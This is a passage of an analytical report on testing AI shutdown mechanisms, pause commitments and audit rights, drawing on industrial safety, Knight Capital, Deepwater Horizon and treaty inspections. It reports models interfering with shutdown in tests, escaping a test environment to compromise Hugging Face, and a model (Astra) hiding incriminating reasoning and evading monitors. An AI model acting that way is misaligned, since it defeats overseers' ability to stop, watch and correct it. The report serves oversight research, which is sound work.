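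The model also helps an evaluator decide what to examine first, which depends on whether the inspector is bound to an inspection rate. If the inspector decides case by case, violations depend on the cost of inspecting, the chance of finding a violation, and how much the inspector gains from catching one, so the evaluator should look at the inspector's budget, tools and career incentives. If the inspector is bound to a rate, the evaluator should compare that rate and the penalty with the inspectee's likely gain from violating.

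These calculations use the true audit rate, but deterrence depends on the rate the developer expects. If the regulator audits 30 per cent of the time but the developer believes the rate is 10 per cent, the threat deters only violations that would gain the developer up to about 4, instead of 17. The regulator could close much of that gap without doing more audits by publishing its rate in a form that developers can verify.

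## Testing whether a shutdown mechanism works on demand

A shutdown mechanism that operators rarely use can break without anyone noticing. Chemical plants and oil rigs have long had this problem with emergency valves, alarms and trip systems, which may sit idle for years and then have to work within seconds. Engineers in those industries have developed ways to estimate whether such equipment will work, and an evaluator can use them to test the execution link of the deterrence chain, where somebody triggers the shutdown.

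### How long a hidden fault lasts

The main measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD). IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines the average PFD as the system's mean unavailability. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* explains that this average can mean either the chance that the system fails to respond to a demand or the fraction of time it is out of action. A value of 1 per cent means that the mechanism is out of action, without its operators knowing, for three to four days a year on average.

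Operators look for hidden faults with proof tests, which they repeat at regular intervals. Suppose that hidden faults appear at a constant rate of λ per year and that operators test every T years, repairing whatever they find. If the mechanism works at the end of a test, the probability that it has failed by a time t later is

1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

as long as λt is small. The probability starts at zero and climbs in nearly a straight line to λT just before the next test, so its average is half of that:

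PFD ≈ λT/2

The chapter *Calculation of System Reliability Metrics* integrates over the interval to get the exact average, 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT). With 0.02 failures a year and yearly tests, the approximation gives 1 per cent and the exact formula 0.993 per cent. Quarterly tests reduce the figure to 0.25 per cent.

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, limits the approximation to equipment that faces no more than one demand a year and no more than two demands per proof test. The approximation also assumes that repairs take little time compared with the test interval. A company that halts one of its models every week doesn't need the formula, because it can count how often the halts work.

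The failure rate λ is hard to estimate for a single device. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a component with a failure rate close to the one above would pass about 56 yearly tests before the first hidden fault appeared. A plant with 25 such components would see a failed test about every two years. A developer with one shutdown mechanism therefore can't learn the mechanism's failure rate from testing it for a few years.

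### Partial tests, shared faults and damage from testing

The formula also assumes that a proof test finds every hidden fault. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this assumption overly optimistic for many applications, because a complete test may require operators to deliberately disrupt the process, which can be impractical or dangerous. Operators often run a partial test instead, such as moving a valve partway.

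Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), a paper from a maker of control equipment, splits the faults into those that the test can find and those that it can't. If C is the share it can find and L is the lifetime of the system, then

PFD ≈ C × λT/2 + (1 − C) × λL/2

Suppose the test finds 90 per cent of faults and the system stays in service for ten years. With yearly tests, the faults the test can find contribute 0.9 per cent to the probability of failure on demand, and the faults it misses contribute 1 per cent. More frequent testing reduces only the first figure, so even daily tests would leave the total at about 1 per cent.

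Adding a second shutdown mechanism helps if the two fail independently. The system then fails on demand only if both have failed, with an average probability of λ²T²/3, or about 0.013 per cent with yearly tests. But a shared power supply or a wrong instruction in the maintenance manual can disable both at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If such failures make up 10 per cent of the total, the Yokogawa formula gives a probability of about 0.11 per cent, eight times as high.

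Testing can cause failures too. Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests* lists the steps of a proof test, which include taking the system out of service and putting it back. The system provides no protection while it is out of service, and if a technician forgets to reconnect it, it stays disabled until somebody notices. Repeated tests can also wear equipment out.

The table uses a fault rate of 0.02 a year throughout and assumes that the hazardous process keeps running during tests.

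| Assumption | Yearly tests | Quarterly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests find every fault and do no harm | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| Tests find 90% of faults over a ten-year life | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Each test disables the mechanism for a day | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| One test in 200 leaves the mechanism dead until the next test | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| Two mechanisms, with 10% of failures in common | 0.11% | 0.03% |

When each test takes a day, quarterly testing gains nothing, because the mechanism is switched off for four days a year. Operators can avoid this gap in protection by pausing the dangerous activity during the test or by keeping a second mechanism running.

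### What a run of successes can prove

A program fails when it meets conditions that its code doesn't handle. Unlike a valve, which corrodes, the code stays the same until somebody changes it, so *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* treats demands on safety software as a series of trials with a constant probability of failure, p. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n.

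To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a shutdown command works at least 95 per cent of the time, an evaluator needs 59 successful tests and no failures. The run of successes must be long enough that a command with a 5 per cent failure rate would complete it less than 5 per cent of the time. Such a command would pass 58 tests in a row with probability 0.95^58, or 5.1 per cent, and 59 tests with probability 4.8 per cent.

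The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. After n tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the probability of failure, p, is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Supporting a claim of 99 per cent reliability therefore takes about 300 tests without a failure, and 99.9 per cent takes about 3,000. The rule is less accurate when n is small. For ten tests it gives a limit of 30 per cent, while the exact figure is 26 per cent. Ten successful tests are therefore compatible with a switch that fails one time in four.

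If one test fails, the evaluator needs 93 tests in total to make the 95 per cent claim. If engineers then fix the fault, the earlier tests were run on a different system, so strictly the count starts again. It also restarts after any software update that affects the shutdown path. At one test a week, 59 tests take more than a year, and few AI companies go that long without changing their serving software.

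Both calculations are valid only if the tests resemble real demands. Suppose a shutdown command always works on an idle server but fails when the server is overloaded. An engineer who tests it 59 times on quiet Sunday mornings will get 59 successes, but those results won't show whether the command works under heavy load. An evaluator should therefore list the conditions under which somebody would need the command, such as heavy traffic, a partial network failure or an intruder in the company's systems, and spread the tests across them.

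### The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. The last physical barrier was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed. Its blind shear ram has blades that cut the drill pipe and then seal the well. An automatic "deadman" system was designed to close the ram if the rig lost power, communications and hydraulic supply.

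The deadman system had two control pods, blue and yellow, either of which could close the ram alone. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) found wiring faults in both. The faults in the blue pod had drained a battery and disabled the pod before the accident. In the yellow pod, miswiring made the two coils on a crucial valve oppose each other, so the valve would have stayed shut if both coils had received power. A flat battery had probably disabled one coil, which let the other open the valve.

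The Board concluded that the ram most likely began to close that day because one fault had cancelled out another. But the drill pipe had buckled off-centre, and the blades punctured it without sealing the well. The Board acknowledged that it couldn't rule out all the other sequences earlier investigators had proposed.

Crews had tested parts of the preventer every week, but only the ones they needed for daily drilling. Regulations let them test the ram with its low-pressure control, although the deadman system used a separate high-pressure control. Neither US regulations nor industry guidance required any test of the deadman system. A study the offshore regulator had commissioned in 2003 warned that operators would first learn of a fault in such a system when it failed in an emergency.

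After the accident, an industry standard called for a test of the whole deadman system. The Board considered this inadequate. Each pod contains two electronic modules, and the crew sees the same successful result whether all four modules work or only one does. The Deepwater Horizon's preventer could have passed despite its faulty wiring, as long as the blue pod's batteries were still good. The faulty wiring could not have passed the manufacturer's factory procedure, which tests every module separately, gives each one 15 seconds to act, and checks that the system doesn't fire when only the power or only the hydraulic supply is missing.

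In the first round of their own tests, the investigators believed that switches on the test equipment let them power one coil or both. Later work showed that the equipment powered both coils when they selected one, and only one when they selected both, so they had to reinterpret the results.

The Board's report also describes alarm tests at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion occurred in 2005. Technicians tested a high-level alarm every six months by pushing its float up with a metal rod, which concealed a defect in the float. The manufacturer recommended raising the liquid level instead. An AI developer would make a similar mistake by testing a shutdown mechanism with a stop command typed directly into a server, if in an emergency the command would have to go through a dashboard and a login service.

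### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had no tested way to stop its trading software. In July 2012, a technician installing new code on eight servers missed one. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, that server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it when markets opened on 1 August. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's router sent out millions of orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million per minute.

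The old function originally counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the function, so nobody discovered that it no longer stopped.

Knight's staff received warnings, but no action followed. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't intended such messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limit.

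Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and no guidance for technicians on when to disconnect it. The technicians tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which worsened the problem by activating the old function on those servers as well.

Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011. According to the SEC, the review largely consisted of listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. Such a review can't reveal that a control is missing. An evaluator can look for missing controls by starting with the things that might need stopping and asking how somebody would stop each one.

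Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million because of a test. In October 2011 it ran a weekend disaster recovery exercise with artificial data, and one trading desk was still using the data to quote prices on Monday morning. Knight fixed that error without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. In 2013 it agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

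### What has to stop in an AI company

"Shutting down the model" can mean several things. A company may be training a new model, running thousands of copies of an older one for customers, and using others as agents, which act on outside systems such as websites and code repositories. Stopping the program that runs an agent doesn't necessarily stop a job the agent has already started on somebody else's computer.

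| What must stop | What counts as stopped | A test that avoids a full outage |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | No processor is updating the model, and no automatic process restarts the run | Halt the run just after it saves its progress, then watch for restarts |
| Copies serving users | No copy answers requests, including copies on partners' servers | Move users off one group of servers, shut the group down and send it requests |
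| Agents with outside access | No further action reaches an outside system, including from queued tasks | Run an agent against a dummy website, revoke its access and record its last action |

These are partial tests, so the evaluator should record what they leave out. Shutting down one group of servers at a time can eventually cover every group, but it won't show whether the control system can stop them all at once. A developer can test a simultaneous shutdown before releasing a model, when no customers depend on it, and repeat the test during planned maintenance.

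Two stop commands may also share a cause of failure. If both rely on the same login service, a single outage disables both. The same can happen if the on-call system runs on the model the company wants to stop. An evaluator can look for such links by switching off each supporting service in a test environment and retrying the stop commands.

Some AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so at least one shutdown method should work without the model's cooperation, such as cutting power or cancelling the passwords and keys it uses.

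Every test needs a time limit, and a stop that comes after it should count as a failure. Suppose a company needs 5 minutes to reach the person on call, 20 to get a decision and 10 to revoke an agent's access. An agent that acts on an outside system every ten seconds would take 210 more actions in those 35 minutes. The company should first try to shorten the 20-minute decision, because a faster off switch could save at most 10 minutes.

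The company also has to decide who may order a shutdown. For blowout preventers, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged that if a person has to start the sequence, it is difficult to expect fewer than one failure in 100 activations. An evaluator can call the people on the rota at unannounced times and record whether they answer, whether they believe they have the authority, and whether their credentials work.

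The decision to stop a model becomes harder as more customers rely on it. If a hospital or a power company has built the model into its daily work, stopping it may cause harm. Developers can prepare a fallback, such as an older model or a reduced service, and test switching to it when they test the shutdown.

### Legal duties

Lawmakers began to consider shutdown mechanisms seriously in 2026, but most of the results are still proposals. The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California legislators passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers, before they began training a large model, to have the means for a prompt "full shutdown".

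Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026 (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would require large developers to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred. The developer would have to act "as soon as practicable" and confirm that it had done so, and the department would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or technical records.

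The bill provides for verification after an order but doesn't require testing the mechanism beforehand. The standards the secretary would publish for shutting systems down would be voluntary. A developer could therefore appear to comply for years with a switch that had stopped working. The bill covers only companies that offer their systems to others and earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. Its list of required abilities doesn't mention training runs.

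California's proposals go further on testing. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed in September, asked officials to advise on a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation verifying on an ongoing basis that it works. Their recommendations, which appeared in November with the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), call for verified protocols for shutting models down and for state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If legislators adopt them, someone will have to define "verified". One successful demonstration a year would support only a weak claim, because after a single success the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate is 95 per cent.

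*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Testers need the same answers, because without them there is no agreed standard for success.

### A reliable switch that nobody expects to be used

Even a switch that passes all these tests deters misconduct only if the other party expects somebody to use it. Suppose an employee is considering running a forbidden experiment on a company's model, and believes that managers would use the switch in one such case out of ten. If engineers test the switch four times as often and cut its failure rate from 1 to 0.25 per cent, the chance of a halt rises only from 9.9 to 9.98 per cent, which is unlikely to change the employee's mind.

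The same reasoning applies to a developer that receives a government order. The House bill caps the fine at $20 million for each day a company disobeys. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day and would lose far more by refusing than by complying. One that earns $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to stop, although the Attorney General could also take it to court. The second company's switch might pass every test, and an evaluator could still have good reason to doubt that the company would use it when ordered.

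## Checking whether a pause commitment would be kept

To keep a pause commitment, a company has to halt its most valuable project and accept idle chips, a late product and an opportunity for competitors.

Some pause commitments are promises and others are threats. "We will stop training if our model becomes this dangerous" is a promise that binds only the company making it. "We will slow down as long as you do, and speed up again if you don't" is a threat aimed at rivals. An evaluator tests a promise by looking at what the company would lose by breaking it, but testing a threat requires finding out what the rivals expect and whether the threat has changed their plans.

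Becker's condition for deterrence also applies to a promise, with the company as the potential violator and the cost of a pause, K, in place of the gain. Self-interest alone keeps the promise only if

P × F > K

Suppose a pause would cost a company $100 million, and outsiders would notice and respond to a breach half the time. To deter a breach, the resulting fines, lost customers and resignations would have to cost the company more than $200 million. Executives may also keep a promise because they believe in it, but an evaluator can't assume they will.

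### Reading the text

The evaluator should start with the published text and look for the condition that triggers the pause, the person who declares that it has been met, the work that must stop, the condition for resuming, and any clause that lets the company avoid pausing. If one of these is missing or vague, the company may be able to comply with the text without stopping any work.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that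 level.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and may make decisions without the group. The board can reverse a decision. Under this text, nobody outside the company can order or prolong a halt.

The halt clause ends when OpenAI has specified its standards, which it could do in a day, before putting them into practice. A separate passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while development continues, but OpenAI itself judges what is sufficient. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective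 than the other developer.

Comparing versions of a pause commitment shows whether a company is strengthening or weakening it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, restricted development as soon as the company forecast that a model would reach the Critical risk level. Only safety work could continue until there were enough safeguards to bring the remaining risk down a level. The framework called pausing a "last resort (but potentially necessary)".

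Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The original wording was less direct. As quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, it said the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic also left the safeguards for the highest levels largely undefined.

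Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pause commitment. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that the company cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. Anthropic promises to follow them in some cases where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

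| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches a Critical level | Models outgrow the safeguards their level requires | None for stopping alone |
| Who decides | The chief executive, whom the board can reverse | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside review of some risk reports |
| Required action | Halt further development | Pause development and deployment | Publish risk reports and grade itself against public goals |
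| Condition for resuming | OpenAI has specified standards for the Critical level | The required safeguards are in place | Not applicable |
| Ways out | A rival releases a comparable system with weaker safeguards, or OpenAI revises the text | Anthropic revises the text | Rivals don't follow the industry-wide measures, or Anthropic revises the text |

Each company can also revise its own commitment. Anthropic lists three further versions of its policy between April and the end of May 2026. An evaluator should therefore record which version was in force when a training run began, who can approve a change, and whether a change can apply to a model already in training. A company could make its promise more binding by stating that each run falls under the version in force on the day it started.

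### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise

Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

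Anthropic (2026) also said that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. The company said it had applied the stricter safeguards in such cases, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to act.

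Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could build alone. The think tank RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken a promise, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. Critics also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

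The argument about competitors may be right about what is best for the world, but it is also a reason to doubt similar promises. A pause commitment matters most when a company would lose a lot by stopping, and competition is the reason it would lose so much. Anthropic changed the text openly and before it reached the levels in question, so nobody who read the new version would rely on a pause. But an evaluator who had counted on the 2023 promise would still have been wrong about what the company would do in 2026.

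### Running a decision drill

An evaluator can use a decision drill to investigate whether a company's executives would agree that the trigger for a pause had been met, and how long they would take to decide. The evaluator can't learn either from reading the published policy. In the drill, the executives receive a fictitious evaluation result and act on it under that policy while observers take notes.

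The drill's fictitious test result should be ambiguous, since Anthropic's experience suggests that real ones will be. For example, a model in training might have broken into four of ten hardened systems, with hints from a tester in two of those cases, six weeks before the release date. Before any discussion, each leader privately writes down whether the trigger has been met. If seven leaders split four to three, the company needs a clearer trigger, whatever they then decide. The drill should end with a signed order that names the training runs to stop, because staff would have to guess what an agreement to "slow down" requires.

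| What observers record | How they record it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decision | Hours from delivery of the result to a signed order | The training run would have finished first |
| Disputes over the trigger | Private written answers, then the arguments made aloud | Leaders ask for more tests without setting a deadline |
| Who can overrule | Each participant names the person, and observers compare the answers with the policy | Participants name different people |
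| Cost | Finance staff price the idle chips and the delay | Nobody has an estimate, or the estimate ends the discussion |

The cost estimate is the value of K in the formula above. Repeating the drill with a competitor about to release a similar model shows how readily the leaders invoke a clause about rivals.

A failed drill is more informative than a successful one because the leaders lose nothing by halting an imaginary run. If they can't agree to stop an imaginary run, they will probably struggle to stop a real one. The company can give the drill a small real consequence by agreeing beforehand to stop an actual training run for an hour if the drill ends in a halt. That would also test whether the order reaches the engineers.

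A surprise drill would be more realistic, but leaders who believed the result was real might alert a regulator or investors. They could instead agree to a drill at an unknown date within the next three months. Someone must then be able to confirm within minutes whether a warning is real, or leaders may dismiss a real one as the drill.

OpenAI's 2023 framework called for safety drills at least once a year, partly to test the company's responses against "the pressures of our business or our culture". It also included a scenario that could serve as a script for a pause drill. Staff discover a better way to prompt models and forecast that a model in training will reach the Critical risk level in cybersecurity within six months. The advisory group and the chief executive agree, training stops until safeguards are ready, and the board doesn't object. A useful drill would have to include the disagreements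 that this scenario leaves out. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of continuous attacks on its own safeguards. Those attacks can test whether a safeguard holds, but not whether executives would stop a project.

AI companies rehearse emergencies. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the political and public reaction to an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water, and their planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that teams "work through a range of potential scenarios" but didn't mention a decision to stop training. Anthropic declined to comment. These exercises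 assume the harm has already happened, so a pause drill would have to start earlier, while the company can still prevent it.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company then halted jobs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, and let each job resume after checking it. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

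On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that after testing Astra, an upcoming model, the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported, citing a White House official, that OpenAI had voluntarily told the US administration it would delay the release.

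OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described the two-week stop and reported that the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller runs were continuing, to test safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. Many Astra jobs had also yet to be moved to more secure systems. The company wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

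The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI announced this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which said that new safety and security requirements were in place but did not report what the smaller runs had shown. The company was still holding back some small experimental runs. It confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. On 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. A limited set of organisations got access first, with paying users and developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

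OpenAI based its decision to release Astra largely on its own tests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs with its usual safeguards off, and Astra never did. The rule of three applies here too, so the strength of Astra's result depends on the number of runs.

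However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released Astra anyway, citing its better behaviour overall.

The episode is good evidence that OpenAI can carry out a pause. By its own account, the company can stop a major form of training for two weeks, hold back its largest run and restart jobs selectively. Its leaders also accepted delays while a competitor, Anthropic, carried on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, four days before the 18 August statement, Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. An outside evaluator could strengthen this evidence by checking logs of which jobs ran on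 which chips and when.

It is harder to tell whether the framework caused the pause. According to OpenAI's September account, the two-week stop came after the Hugging Face incident, so that breach may have prompted it, rather than the Critical threshold. OpenAI did follow its framework in tightening security once it suspected that Astra was Critical. But it publicly confirmed that level only after the large run had restarted, and it never announced a halt to all development of Astra. The framework's wording is loose enough that a defender of the company could argue that the new security requirements were the standards the framework called for, so a complete halt wasn't necessary.

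Other pressures could have produced the same pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns.

We can learn almost nothing about deterrence from the pause. OpenAI set the condition, judged whether its model met it, and decided when to resume. To show that the commitment had deterred anyone, an evaluator would need evidence that managers had avoided a risky step because they expected it to trigger a pause, such as a training plan they had changed months earlier. One pause of a few weeks also doesn't show what the company would do if stopping meant losing a year.

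### The September statements on slowing down

Within nine hours on Saturday 12 September, the heads of four leading AI developers endorsed a slower pace of model development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that morning that companies needed to pace the development of models. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

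Most of what the AI company leaders endorsed depended on other people. Amodei wanted governments to help the companies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also proposed an international "speed limit" on models that improve themselves, and acknowledged that getting China's cooperation would be hard. In his view, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them. The step Anthropic committed to on its own was giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

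The executives promised very little, judged by the five features of a pause commitment. They named no capability that would trigger a slowdown and no training run that they would stop. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were a bid to shape regulation in their favour. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. That decision could be costly, so it is better evidence of intent than a social media post, though a company may have other reasons to delay a share sale.

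The statements don't amount to a threat either, because no lab said how it would respond if another continued at full speed, and Amodei looked to governments for enforcement. OpenAI's August pause may have made it easier for rivals to endorse slowing down, but they may also have been responding to an Anthropic researcher's recent resignation and public warning, or to the pressure on Congress to act. To measure the effect on a rival, an evaluator would need that rival's training schedule from before and after each event.

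### Whether the law makes a published framework binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and it bans misleading statements about compliance. The law targets catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Under SB 53, a company can face an outside penalty for breaking a published promise, which it would not under a purely voluntary policy.

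An early dispute shows how much depends on the wording. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking that law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI had rated the coding model High in cybersecurity. Its framework requires models at that level to have safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, and the Midas Project said the company hadn't put them in place.

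OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only to models that can also act independently over long periods, which it believed this one couldn't do. It called its own wording "ambiguous". In the table of rules for High cyber ability, the phrase about long-range autonomy appears in the column describing the risk but not in the column of required safeguards. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of such autonomy and relied on proxies. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

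The penalties may also be too small. Nolan reports that they could reach millions of dollars, depending on how serious a violation is and how long it lasts. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, like the one in the shutdown example, such a fine would add little to F. Losing customers or staff after an official finding might cost it far more.

Companies also choose which promises go into the document the law covers. On 28 May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its obligations under California and European law, and said its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond those obligations. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law lets a company adopt a plan of its choice and change it as needed. Before relying on SB 53 to enforce a pause, an evaluator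 should check whether the promise appears in the company's compliance document for that law, and whether the company could remove it before the condition for pausing is met.

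## Checking whether audit and inspection rights can be used

A company can quietly abandon a safety promise if nobody outside can see its records. Treaties, contracts and laws often give outsiders a right to inspect, but the right may be useless in practice. The inspectors may lack equipment, the host may stall, or the officials entitled to request an inspection may decide it is too costly. Arms control organisations have worked on these problems for decades.

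### Treaty inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, but no member has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. The accused state has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the inspectors, and its executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of the council's members vote to do so within 12 hours.

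The treaty gives the host at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. The host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, but it can wait up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them in. Five days can pass between notice and entry, and the vehicle records are meant to make it harder to remove evidence during that time. The host may also limit what the inspectors see to protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment, logging off computers or letting them enter only a random sample of rooms that they pick.

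Britain began practising such inspections at its own military sites in the late 1980s, while the treaty was still under negotiation. The OPCW has since run mock inspections in states that volunteer. Inspectors and hosts negotiate the boundary of the site, argue over which rooms are secret, and practise taking samples. This tests the timetable and the inspectors' skills, but volunteers want the exercise to succeed, so they may not delay the inspectors as a real violator would want to.

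A mock inspection also can't show whether any government would request a real one. The United States has publicly accused other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, including Iran, of breaking it without asking for a challenge inspection. A government may fear that an inspection that finds nothing would clear a guilty state, that the request would expose its intelligence sources, or that the accused would demand an inspection in return. Potential violators can foresee this reluctance, so the right to request an inspection may deter them less.

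The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force, so nobody can request an inspection under it yet. Its preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, rehearses inspections in the meantime. The treaty would allow a team of up to 40 inspectors to search as much as 1,000 square kilometres for signs of a nuclear explosion. At least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to approve the search, whereas a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless that treaty's council blocks it. An evaluator should check whether an audit needs approval or goes ahead unless blocked, because a country or company with allies on a council can more easily prevent approval than win a vote to block an inspection.

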